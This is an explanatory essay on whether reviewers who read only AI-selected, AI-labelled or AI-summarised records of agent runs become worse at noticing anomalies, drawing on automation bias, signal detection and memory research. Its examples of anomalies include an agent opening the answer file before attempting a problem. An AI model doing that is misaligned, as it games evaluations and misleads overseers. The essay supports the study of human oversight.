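# Do overseers who only review AI-compiled evidence lose the ability to notice anomalies?

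## What the question asks and how noticing can be measured

Organisations that build, test or use AI systems keep records of what those systems do, and people read the records to find out whether anything went wrong. A record may be a medical image, a clinical note or a log. For an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, it is a transcript of the full run, including the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. Some of this checking is compulsory, because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). But there are now more records than people can read, and AI systems do much of the reading first.

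AI-compiled evidence is material that an AI system has selected, labelled or summarised before a human reviewer sees it. For example, suppose a company ran an agent ten thousand times last month. A second AI system goes through the transcripts, picks out fifty, labels each one ("tool failure", "possible access to the answers") and writes a paragraph on what happened. The reviewer reads the fifty paragraphs and opens a transcript when its paragraph worries her. The labelled summaries are AI-compiled evidence, and the transcripts themselves are the raw records.

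The worry is that someone who only reviews AI-compiled evidence becomes worse at noticing anomalies, meaning anything in the records that is abnormal and matters to her task. This worry comes partly from memory research, which finds that people remember material they produced better than material they only read (the generation effect), and partly from decades of studies of people who supervise machines. It matters a great deal whether an anomaly is anticipated, meaning someone specified it in advance (for instance in the overnight system's instructions), or unanticipated.

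### What triage, labels and summaries can hide

Triage means sorting records so that only some reach a human. It hides whole records, 9,950 in this case, and the reviewer cannot learn what was in them from the fifty she sees. The usual tool is a scanner, a program (often a language model with a written rubric) that searches transcripts for a specified pattern.

Labelling puts a category on a record before the reviewer has judged it. She can still see the evidence, but the label can displace her own reading of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to a category they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The researchers simulated the product,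 making the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and provide little information about error rates in a clinic.

A summary is shorter than the record it replaces, so it can omit a detail even when triage let the record through. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three published audits of clinical notes drafted by AI from recorded consultations, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Fox and colleagues then tested whether a second AI could catch omissions, using AI judges of eight designs to score 500 pairs of notes, each pair containing a clean note and a copy with a single error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing,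 where chance would give 50%. Physicians in a separate study that the paper cites caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to AI judges. This offers little reassurance about a reviewer who has only the summary, because she has no source to compare it with.

### Four ways to miss an anomaly

Suppose the ten thousand transcripts contain an anomaly that the reviewer's report does not mention. She may never have seen it, because triage left it out or the summary dropped it. It may have been on her screen without her attending to it. She may have looked straight at it without knowing the normal pattern well enough to see the departure. Or she may have lost the skill that would have let her notice it a year ago. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring an AI system: the information is available, overseers detect the relevant cues, and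 they interpret those cues correctly. These roughly correspond to seeing, attending and knowing what is normal. Decay weakens detection and interpretation more slowly, and a single day's results will not reveal it.

Automation bias, a well-studied form of inattention, is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator, following a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced 94 of the 100 events that needed a response. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges could not. The aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, but it missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided group missed 0.18. Everyone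 had the same gauges and map, so the gap comes entirely from a difference in noticing. Too much trust in the aid did not cause the gap, since the aided students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%.

A review of such studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. It also found that complacency, a related lapse of attention, occurs when several tasks compete for attention, as the joystick and the gauges did. A reviewer who reads one transcript at a time has fewer distractions, so the size of the students' lapse may not carry over to her.

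People need to see normal cases to learn the normal pattern. The plant operators whom Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who opens only flagged transcripts sees mainly suspected problems, which makes it hard to learn what an uneventful run looks like. Software can also lack this background. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, ran scanners over agent transcripts to look for flaws in the tests the agents were taking. In one test, the scanners flagged missing software packages as a fault, although the test's designers had left them out on purpose.

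Deskilling is a lasting fall in what a person can do unaided, caused by lack of practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* follows Berzin and Topol in distinguishing it from never-skilling, in which a beginner fails to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have developed it. Bainbridge gave the classic argument for expecting both. Automation removes the ordinary work through which operators maintain the knowledge they need when the automation fails, so the most successful systems may need the most operator training. Some people were already concerned that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to people who supervise AI agents. It fits them imperfectly, because a plant operator may have to take over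 within seconds and much of what Bainbridge feared was the loss of manual skill, whereas someone reading a finished transcript can reread it. Her claim that people acquire knowledge only through use and feedback does still apply.

These failures need different remedies, but counting misses does not distinguish them. An unaided test, which measures what a reviewer detects without the AI's help, partly does. Removing the flags should restore detection in a reviewer who had been deferring to them, but not in one whose skill has decayed. A reviewer who is only unfamiliar with normal runs should improve after reading a batch of raw transcripts. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) makes much the same distinctions among an expert who has lost touch with the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the aid, and one whose competence has deteriorated.

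### Shown times noticed

For any one anomaly, the chance of a find is the chance that it reaches the reviewer multiplied by the chance that she notices it once it is in front of her:

P(found) = P(shown) × P(noticed | shown)

As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain an anomaly and a reviewer has time to read 200. If she picks the 200 at random, they will contain 0.4 anomalies on average, and if she notices 60% of the anomalies she sees, she will find 0.24. Suppose instead that triage selects the 200 and includes 15 of the 20 anomalies, but she reads flagged material less well and notices only 40%. She will then find 6 on average. If nobody anticipated this kind of anomaly and triage flags it no more often than chance, the 200 transcripts will again contain 0.4 anomalies on average, and at the 40% rate she will find 0.16.

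| What the reviewer reads | Anomalies in her 200 | Share noticed | Found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transcripts | 0.4 | 60% | 0.24 |
| Flagged transcripts, anticipated anomalies | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Flagged transcripts, unanticipated anomalies | 0.4 | 40% | 0.16 |

With triage, the reviewer finds 25 times as many anticipated anomalies as she would by reading at random, and her noticing rate would have to fall below 1.6% before random reading did as well. Triage doesn't show her any more of the unanticipated anomalies, so when her noticing rate falls she finds fewer of them, here by a third. A count of total finds would hide this loss. If just one of the twenty anomalies were anticipated, she would still find more in total with triage (on average about 0.45, against 0.24 without it), and her manager would see an improvement even though she was missing more of the unanticipated anomalies.

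The 75% catch rate is optimistic for such a short list. Mohl and colleagues compared their scanners with human graders on four prespecified kinds of flaw. Depending on the flaw and the model, a single scanner caught between 17% and 93% of the flaws that the graders confirmed. The scanner that caught 93% also wrongly flagged 14% of the sound transcripts. At those rates, the invented example would produce about 1,400 flags. The reviewer can read only 200 of them, so she would find about one anomaly instead of six. With the scanner that caught 17% and wrongly flagged 8% of the sound transcripts, she would find 0.34 anomalies on average, hardly better than if she read transcripts at random.

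Even these rates may overstate how well the scanners performed, because the graders could see the scanners' output while grading and may have relied on it. To estimate what the scanners had missed, Mohl and colleagues also had to sample unflagged transcripts, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged from each test. A team that opens only flagged records cannot estimate P(shown).

The drop in noticing from 60% to 40% is also an assumption, and it builds the worry into the example. Noticing could instead rise, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. In the example, one transcript in 500 is anomalous, but among those that triage selects the rate is 15 in 200, or 7.5%. The higher rate might keep the reviewer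 more alert. Whether that outweighs automation bias has to be measured, using the same anomalies in both conditions. The scanners in the study by Mohl and colleagues mostly flagged severe flaws more readily than mild ones, so a reviewer may do well on flagged records simply because their anomalies are more conspicuous.

### Fewer reports need not mean less ability

Noticing has a complication of its own. A reviewer can raise her share of detected anomalies to 100% by reporting every transcript, so the hit rate H (the share of anomalous records that she reports) means little without the false-alarm rate F (the share of normal records that she reports). Signal detection theory combines the two. It supposes that each record gives the reviewer some impression of oddness, that impressions from normal and from anomalous records form two overlapping bell curves, and that she reports whatever lies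 beyond a line she has drawn. Two numbers describe her:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, 16% about −1 and 2% about −2. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells anomalies from normal cases, as the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold above which she reports an anomaly. It is 0 midway between the curves and rises as she requires more evidence before reporting.

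Suppose an overseer starts with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A year later, her hits have fallen to 50% and her false alarms to 2%. Her d′ is still about 2, but her c has risen to about 1. Despite the drop in hits, she can still tell anomalous transcripts from normal ones as well as before, but she now needs stronger evidence to report one. On a pile of 15 anomalous and 185 normal transcripts, she used to file about 42 reports, 30 of them mistaken, and now files about 11, fewer than 4 of them mistaken. If her hits had fallen to 50% while her false alarms stayed at 16%, her d′ would have halved to about 1, which would be a real loss of ability.

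The distinction matters in practice because a criterion can change quickly, unlike a skill. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the extra misses that occur when targets are rare as shifts in criterion. Gan and Gan give an example from a mathematical model, in which an organisation that has just lost its automated checker detects 21.5% of errors if it tolerates 5% false alarms and 50.6% if it tolerates 20%, with no change in skill. A missed anomaly does the same harm whatever the cause, but a new instruction about when to report may correct an overly strict criterion, while restoring lost sensitivity takes training or better evidence.

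Measuring d′ precisely takes many cases. With 100 flawed and 100 clean cases, its standard error is about 0.25 by Gan and Gan's calculation, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.7 between two such tests could easily be noise. Detection of unanticipated anomalies is even harder to measure, because a reviewer who has come across one in a test will look for more. An experimenter can plant one unexpected anomaly per person and count how many people report it, but this gives a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. It also doesn't show whether people who said nothing missed the anomaly or saw it and thought it not worth mentioning.

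## Memory experiments on producing, sorting and reading

Memory is easier to test than noticing, because an experimenter can control exactly what people see and then test their memory of it. Part of the worry about reviewers rests on memory experiments, and the best known are the five in Slamecka and Graf's *The Generation Effect* (1978), which tested whether students at the University of Toronto remembered a word better when they had come up with it themselves. Students free to choose any word might have chosen ones they would have remembered anyway, so Slamecka and Graf designed a task in which everyone ended up with the same words. Students in the generating condition saw a word and a first letter, such as "rapid–f", knew that the rule was "synonym", and said "rapid, fast" aloud. Students in the reading condition saw "rapid–fast" and read it aloud.

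In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 such cards under five rules (associates, members of a category, opposites, synonyms and rhymes), then tried to pick the second word of each pair from a set of three. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them and felt more confident about their choices. Giving students as long as they wanted, rather than four seconds per card, made no significant difference. In the second experiment, 12 students did both tasks, and generating again helped, whether or not they knew a test was coming.

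The third experiment tested which words generating helps people remember. Another 24 students studied 66 rhyming pairs such as "save–cave". Slamecka and Graf tested some students on the second word of each pair, which they had either generated or read, and the rest on the first word, which everyone had read. Generating improved recognition of the second word but not of the first, even though students had to think about the first word to find its rhyme. Generating had the same advantage in the fourth experiment, where students wrote down all the words they could remember over five rounds of study and testing, although the gap narrowed in the last two rounds. In the fifth, students recalled one word of each pair with the other as a prompt. They recalled 68% of the second words they had generated and 61% of those they had read. For the first words, the figures were 53% when they had generated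 the second word and 51% when they had read it, but the experiment was too small to show whether this gap was really narrower than the one for the second words.

A reviewer who reads a transcript and writes her own label for it has produced the label but only read the transcript, just as the students only read the first words, such as "save". The third experiment suggests that she will remember the label better, but gives no reason to expect better memory of the transcript. However, it used only rhymes, and Slamecka and Graf warned that results might differ for pairs linked by meaning.

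### The size of the effect and the theories behind it

Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in a meta-analysis also titled *The generation effect*, pooled 445 effect sizes from 86 studies and found that generating material had an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations over reading it. At that size, the average person who generated the material would outscore about 66% of the people who read it. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, pooled 1,653 estimates from 310 experiments. People remembered 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. Larger studies found somewhat smaller gains, and extrapolating to an infinitely large study reduces the gap to 8 percentage points.

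These averages probably overstate the effect for a reviewer. In many of the experiments, the same person generates some words and reads others, and may neglect the ones she only has to read. McCurdy and colleagues found a gain of 7 points instead of 14 when different people did the two tasks, which is closer to comparing a reviewer who only reads with one who sorts for herself. The gain also shrinks as the list grows. Bertsch and colleagues found a gain of 0.60 standard deviations for lists of up to 25 items and 0.09 for lists of more than 50, and a reviewer may get through hundreds of records. However, the gain is larger after a delay. McCurdy and colleagues found a gap of 10 points on an immediate test and 16 points after more than a day, which suggests that people forget words they generated more slowly than words they read. The longer delay is the relevant one for a reviewer who needs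 to remember last month's transcripts.

Psychologists disagree about why generating helps. McCurdy and colleagues tested seven theories against the pooled results:

| Theory | What it proposes | What McCurdy and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Generating takes more effort, and effort improves memory | Gains of 18 points on easy tasks and 17 on hard ones |
| Selective rehearsal | People who do both tasks neglect the words they read | A smaller gain when different people do each task, but still a gain |
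| Semantic activation | Generating helps only with meaningful material | A gain of 13 points for words and none for nonwords |
| Multifactor | Generating strengthens memory both for the item and for its links to others | Gains on every kind of test, from 10 to 14 points |
| Associative strengthening | Generating ties an item to its context | A gain of 3 points for details of context |
| Item–context trade-off | Attention to the item leaves less for its context | No overall loss for context |
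| Processing account | Generating helps memory for meaning and harms memory for appearance | A gain of 8 points for details such as source, and a loss of 5 for details such as font colour |

The multifactor theory did best among the theories about the item itself, and the processing account did best among those about context. The effort theory failed, so there is little reason to think that making a reviewer's job harder would in itself make her remember more. However, the evidence against the effort theory is weak, because the studies had no common measure of effort.

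How well people remember what they produce also depends on how tightly the task constrains them. A loose task might give only "open–" and ask for any related word, while a tight one asks for the opposite of "open" and supplies the letters "cl". When people had to recall words without prompts, they remembered 48% of those generated under loose constraints and 30% of those generated under tight ones. On recognition tests the figures were 75% and 71%, a difference that could be chance. A reviewer judging a transcript has it in front of her, which makes her task more like recognition than recall, so these results give little reason to prefer free notes to a drop-down menu.

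### Sorting material and choosing examples

Reviewers seldom produce records, but they do sort them, so experiments on sorting are closer to their work. In an experiment that George Mandler published in 1967, four groups went through 52 unrelated words five times. *To Organize Is to Remember* (Ornstein, Trabasso and Johnson-Laird, 1974) gives the results. People who only copied the words into columns later recalled 23.5 of them on average. People asked to sort the words into categories, but not told to expect a test, recalled 32.9. People told to expect a test, but not asked to sort, recalled 32.8, and people given both instructions recalled 31.4. So people who sorted the words remembered about as many as people who were trying to memorise them. Sorting did not improve recall for people who expected a test, so a reader who is trying to remember may lose nothing by not sorting.

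Ornstein and colleagues were not satisfied with this comparison because half of the people who only copied the words had guessed that a test was coming. They ran two experiments, each with 20 students. Every student learned to sort 25 words into five categories that the experimenter had chosen, and repeated another 25 words aloud without sorting them. When the words fell into natural categories, students recalled 18.7 of the sorted words and 10.6 of the others. When the words were unrelated and the categories arbitrary, they recalled 21.2 of the sorted words and 11.5 of the others. Expecting a test did not reliably improve recall of the unsorted, unrelated words, presumably because students could not find a way to organise them.

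The students in these experiments sorted words into categories they had not devised. Some of Mandler's other results seem to suggest that devising the categories would have helped more. He let people sort words into as many categories as they liked, usually between two and seven, and found that they recalled about five more words for each extra category they used. McConkie and Dunn, in *Word sorting and free recall*, found that having more cards in view did not explain why people with more piles recalled more. But people who choose many categories may just have better memories. Schwartz and Humphreys (1976), in *Further examinations of the category-recall function*, instead assigned students to three or six categories at random. After five rounds of sorting, the students with three categories recalled 24.4 of 52 words and those with six recalled 27.9. After ten rounds the figures were 28.1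 and 29.0. The differences were not significant, although with about 15 students in each group the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Some evidence even favours an imposed order. *Effects of constrained recall training on children's performance verbal memory* (Scribner and Cole, 1972) describes an experiment in which West African adults learned a list of 20 words from several categories. Some practised recalling the list for four rounds under a constraint set by the experimenters, while others were reminded of the categories and recalled the words in any order they chose. The constrained group recalled more, and still did in a fifth round when everyone could choose the order.

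In these experiments, people who organised material themselves did not reliably remember it better than people who used a good organisation supplied by someone else. But all the experiments had people do something with the categories, such as putting words into them or using them to recall. An overseer who reads fifty AI-written summaries under ready-made headings may do neither. None of the experiments compared people who sort material with people who spend the same time studying a good finished sorting of it, which is the comparison most relevant to that overseer.

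Choosing which examples to look at is a different kind of control. In *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning*, Markant (2019) describes the evidence that this choice helps in real settings as mixed, and studies one reason it might not help. People choose examples to test hypotheses they already have, so a biased hypothesis can affect what they learn. A reviewer who can open any transcript but opens only those that fit her suspicion may see no more ordinary runs than one who reads only flagged material.

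### Connected text

Word lists are very different from reports and transcripts. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) pooled 129 effect sizes from experiments in which some people read a text and others reconstructed it, for instance by filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences in order. Reconstructing the text improved learning by 0.41 standard deviations on average, almost the same as for word lists. Small studies reported larger gains than big ones, which often means that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. One correction for this lowers the average to 0.28.

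The choice of task mattered, at least for expository texts, which explain or inform. Unscrambling their sentences gave a gain of 0.77, while filling in letters gave only 0.23. For stories, filling in letters gave the larger gain, 0.57 against 0.36, though this difference could be due to chance. The usual explanation is that a task helps when it makes people do something the text does not already prompt. A story's plot connects its events, so readers gain more from attending to the details, whereas readers of an expository text need to work out how the details fit together. Grimaldi, Poston and Karpicke (2015), in *How Does Creating a Concept Map Affect Item-Specific Encoding?*, note something similar for word lists with obvious categories, where attending to individual items typically improves recall. If the same holds for reviewers, then once an AI system has grouped the transcripts, they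 might gain more from examining particular ones than from regrouping them.

The results closest to a reviewer's situation are also the weakest. For texts of more than 900 words, which the transcript of an agent's run can easily exceed, Schindler and Richter found a gain of only 0.05. This estimate rests on 12 effect sizes, and text length made no difference once they allowed for other features of the studies. The gain was 0.60 when people recalled the text freely but 0.03 on other tasks, such as judging whether statements were true, although the second figure rests on just five effect sizes. Questions that went beyond what the text stated come closest to testing understanding. The gain on these was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.57, which is compatible with a sizeable benefit or none.

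### What producing can cost

Producing something can also make memory worse, as with the loss for fonts and colours. Some experiments have found that people remember the order of items less well when they generate the items than when they read them. That could matter for transcripts, where an anomaly may lie entirely in the sequence of events, such as an agent opening the answer file before attempting the problem.

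Labelling something can also make it harder to remember. In the first of six experiments in Lupyan's *From Chair to “Chair”* (2008), 18 people saw 40 pictures of chairs and lamps, each for less than a third of a second at a time. They pressed a button to classify some of the objects as chairs or lamps, and to show whether they liked the others. Later they recognised fewer of the pictures they had classified than of those they had rated for liking. Lupyan suggests that calling something a chair shifts the memory of it towards a typical chair, and the effect was indeed strongest for typical, unambiguous objects. Similarly, a reviewer who files a transcript under "tool failure" might forget the one odd detail that distinguished it from an ordinary tool failure. This could happen even if she chose the label herself, so removing the AI's labels would not necessarily prevent it.

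Lupyan's result and the finding that sorting helps people recall words need not conflict, because the tests differ. Ornstein and colleagues asked which words had been on the list, and categories help people recall them. Lupyan asked people to tell apart chairs that differed slightly, perhaps only in colour or in having armrests, and knowing the category doesn't help with that. Noticing an anomaly often depends on small differences between records of the same kind, so it is more like Lupyan's test.

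Beginners may also learn more by reading. In research on teaching, novices often learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems (the worked-example effect), but this advantage shrinks or reverses as they gain experience. A reviewer who does not yet know what a suspicious transcript looks like might learn more from reading fifty well-explained examples than from sorting fifty unexplained ones. An AI system could supply the explanations, but they would need to be accurate.

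The disadvantage of reading can also disappear with experience. *Processing strategies and the generation effect* (DeWinstanley and Bjork, 2004) found that people who had experienced generating then read later material so much more effectively that generating no longer gave an advantage. If the same held for reviewers, occasionally sorting raw transcripts might help them read summaries better the rest of the time.

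### From memory to noticing

These experiments support a prediction about anomalies only if producing or organising records improves memory of them, better memory means better knowledge of what is normal, and this knowledge helps people notice anomalies.

The link from production to memory has by far the most evidence, but almost all of it concerns short materials, and in the experiments both groups saw the same words. A reviewer of AI-compiled evidence reads a summary instead of the record, so if she remembers less about the records than someone who sorted them by hand, part of the reason is that she never saw them. That loss could easily be larger than the generation effect, and writing her own labels for the summaries would not reduce it.

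It is much less clear that remembering particular items improves knowledge of what is normal, which means knowing how often something happens and how much it varies. In a memory test, participants say whether "fast" was on the list. A reviewer can know that agents usually retry a failed command without remembering any run in which one did. She could also remember a few striking runs in detail and have a poor idea of the ordinary ones. The closest evidence is Schindler and Richter's uncertain estimate for questions that went beyond the text.

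Some evidence suggests that knowing the normal pattern helps people notice departures from it. People who have learned a simple rule for sorting shapes tend later to recognise the exceptions better than the shapes that followed the rule. But those learners had been looking for the rule and had already seen the exceptions, while a reviewer has to notice an anomaly the first time it appears. Reviewers may also miss anomalies for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The aided students in Skitka's flight simulator presumably knew what a normal gauge looked like as well as the unaided students did, but they still missed far more of the events that the aid did not flag.

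Suppose, for illustration, that all three links hold. Memory and noticing would then be correlated, and if the whole correlation reflected memory improving noticing, a loss in memory would carry over in proportion:

loss in noticing = correlation × loss in memory

Nobody has measured this correlation for reviewers. If it were 0.3, which is purely an assumption, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on memory would become 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 standard deviations on noticing. A hit rate of 60% corresponds to a z of about 0.25. Subtracting 0.12 leaves 0.13, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 55%. This supposes that false alarms stay the same and that one standard deviation of noticing ability among reviewers equals one unit of z, another convenient guess. Other assumptions give other hit rates:

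| Effect on memory | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (average for word lists) | 58% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.28 (average for texts, after correction) | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| 0.09 (lists of more than 50 items) | 60% | 59% | 58% |

Most of these losses are small. In the earlier example of ten thousand transcripts, the hit rate fell from 60% to 40% when the reviewer read only flagged material. On the same assumptions, the generation effect could not explain a fall that large, because even a perfect correlation between memory and noticing would leave the hit rate at 44%. A fall below 44% would need another cause, such as automation bias, unfamiliarity with records the reviewer never saw, or loss of skill over a longer period than these experiments cover.

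No known study measures every step from sorting records to noticing anomalies. Such a study would randomly assign people to sort raw records or to read an AI system's sorting of them, test what they remembered and what they took to be normal, then plant anomalies in new records and count how many they noticed without help. It would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in noticing of 0.12 standard deviations. Experiments with AI summaries and AI-suggested labels are much smaller, so they could detect only larger effects.

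## Learning from an AI summary or from the sources

Most experiments on AI summaries are small, but one set comes closer to the size needed to detect a modest effect. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven online and laboratory experiments with a total of 10,462 participants. They predicted that people who learn about a topic from a language model's summary gain shallower knowledge than people who learn from web links, even when the core facts are the same. People using links have to find the useful pages and work out how they fit together, and a summary removes that work. This reasoning resembles the usual explanation of why sorting or reconstructing material helps people remember it.

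*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four of the designs. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group learned about it through Google and the other through ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote the advice. The two groups might have come across different facts, so the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same prepared results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Participants could enter only one query. The third experiment asked for advice on a healthier lifestyle and also kept the platform constant, comparing Google's web links with its AI Overview, a summary that Google generates for a search. In the fourth, other people rated the advice from the third.

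People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. The advice was shorter and less original, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. Later experiments gave the same results on topics that mattered personally to the participants.

The effect could be small even though the results of these large experiments all point in the same direction. With two groups of about 990 people, the second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.13 standard deviations. "Shallower" also may not mean that participants learned less, because Melumad and Yun judged depth from participants' reports, human ratings and computer analysis of the advice, rather than from a test of knowledge. Someone who has learned a lot may still write a short answer if she doesn't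 care much about the task.

People who read summaries also wrote more similar advice. This could happen even if each of them learned as much as a web user, because in the second experiment they had all read the same text, while people with links could open different pages. But similarity could still be a problem for oversight. Three reviewers who each notice 40% of anomalies will together notice 78% if their misses are independent, but only 40% if they all rely on the same summary and miss the same things.

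### What people knew afterwards

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) did use a knowledge test. They randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google, and asked the Google group to switch off Google's AI summaries. Each morning participants received a subtopic, such as eating healthily while travelling, and had to spend at least ten minutes on it. The final test had nine multiple-choice and four open-ended questions. Some tested recall, others asked participants to judge things such as the nutritional quality of two meal plans, and one asked for a new three-day plan.

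The ChatGPT group did worse on average, especially on the questions that required judgement. Participants' diaries suggest this was partly because they let ChatGPT select much of the information, and it tended to provide ready-made solutions rather than the principles behind them. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "tool failure, no further action" may have a conclusion but little to help her judge the next case.

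Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), however, found little difference between using a chatbot and using a search engine. In *Search or Chat?*, they randomly assigned 194 people to one of the two tools to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58. Scores for how well participants justified their own position were also nearly identical, at 2.82 for chatbot users and 2.85 for search users, out of 4. The study was fairly small, and its results are compatible with chatbot users adding anywhere from about 0.4 fewer to about 0.8 more new arguments than search users. Most people also already know the arguments about school uniforms, which leaves little to learn from either tool.

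Time may explain part of the disagreement. Chatbot users in this study spent 479 seconds on research and search users spent 329, whereas Melumad and Yun's summary readers spent less time than the people with links. Perhaps summaries make learning shallower mainly when people use them to finish sooner. This cannot easily explain the results of Mittal and colleagues, who set the same minimum time for both groups, although people could spend longer.

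### Whether people open the sources

An obvious remedy is to put links in the summary, and reviewers of AI agents often get reports that link to the transcripts. Melumad and Yun tested this with roughly 800 participants, some of whom used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, only about one in four of this group clicked on any link, and the group's knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used web search. Since most people ignored the links, the experiment tested the effect of offering sources and provides little evidence about the benefit of reading them. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, thinks following the links would bring some of the benefits of a web search.

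Outside experiments, people may open sources even less often. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a study of AI search tools, cites Pew research in which Google users clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in only 1% of visits. When a summary appeared, they clicked on ordinary results about half as often. But many searches are for simple facts that take only a sentence to answer, and the searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't. A reviewer whose job is to check the summary has far more reason to open the source.

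Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, studied people who were told to check. They randomly assigned 96 students at a Chinese vocational college to use ChatGPT alone, Bing search without AI features, or both in separate browser tabs. The students had up to 20 minutes to resolve a case about after-sales rules in online shopping, using conflicting or incomplete information, and then up to 10 minutes to resolve a similar case with the same tools. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at evidence about sources, such as citations, publishers' names and dates.

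| | ChatGPT only | Web search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on source evidence | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Students who tried to check a claim against a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Students who revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Trust in the tool's help, out of 5 | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Minutes spent on both cases | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Score on the second case | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

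The figures in the first column reflect what the tool allowed as well as what the students were inclined to do. These students could not open outside web pages. Checking meant asking ChatGPT for a second source, and they could look at source evidence only when ChatGPT displayed some.

The comparison between the other two groups is more useful, because both could open the sources. Students who had both ChatGPT and Bing checked claims about as often as those who had only Bing, scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the second case and finished slightly sooner. So an AI answer does not necessarily discourage checking if people have the sources and an instruction to use them. However, the students knew that the researchers were recording their eyes and screens, which may have made them unusually diligent. They also kept their tools for the second case, so their scores do not show what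 they could have done without them.

When Ma and colleagues analysed several habits together, students who compared sources scored higher, but the number of sources they clicked on made no clear difference. The same was true among the 64 students with web access. The higher scores may partly reflect the marking scheme, which gave credit for the quality of sources, and stronger students may have compared more. Even so, a log of how many transcripts a reviewer opened would be weak evidence that she compared them with their summaries.

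In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied CoSLR, a system that helps researchers find the papers on a question and drafts a review of them. Users had to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and approve the final report, but a single confirmation was enough at each step. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02 out of 5, with 22 people (35%) choosing 4 or 5 and 19 choosing 1 or 2. People who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust it more (correlation 0.30).

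These ratings are not evidence that a third of users would skip the checks, because Islam and colleagues did not observe anyone checking, and some people may have taken the question to mean checks beyond the three required ones. The study also did not measure the reports' accuracy, so a rating of 4 might have been reasonable. Lower ratings would not have been especially reassuring either, because the students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their automated aid and still missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce.

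### From gardening advice to anomalies

Most participants in these studies were not experts in what they were researching, most topics were everyday, and nobody had to find an anomaly. The shopping case came closest to requiring this because its materials conflicted, but the students knew they should look for problems.

Some of these differences favour a professional reviewer. Melumad and Yun's participants received the same payment however good their advice was, so they had little reason to read beyond the summary. A reviewer may have to answer for what she misses. She also knows more about her subject than a first-time gardener knows about gardening, so she might notice that a summary is implausible or incomplete. But expertise does not remove automation bias, and a summary that omits an anomaly can still be plausible.

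Two other differences make a summary riskier for an overseer than for someone researching gardening advice for a friend. Gardening websites repeat one another, so someone who skips one will probably find the same facts elsewhere, but the transcript is the only full record of an agent's run. Advice also depends mostly on the main points, which a good summary keeps, whereas an anomaly may be one odd command among hundreds of ordinary ones, and the same summary could leave it out.

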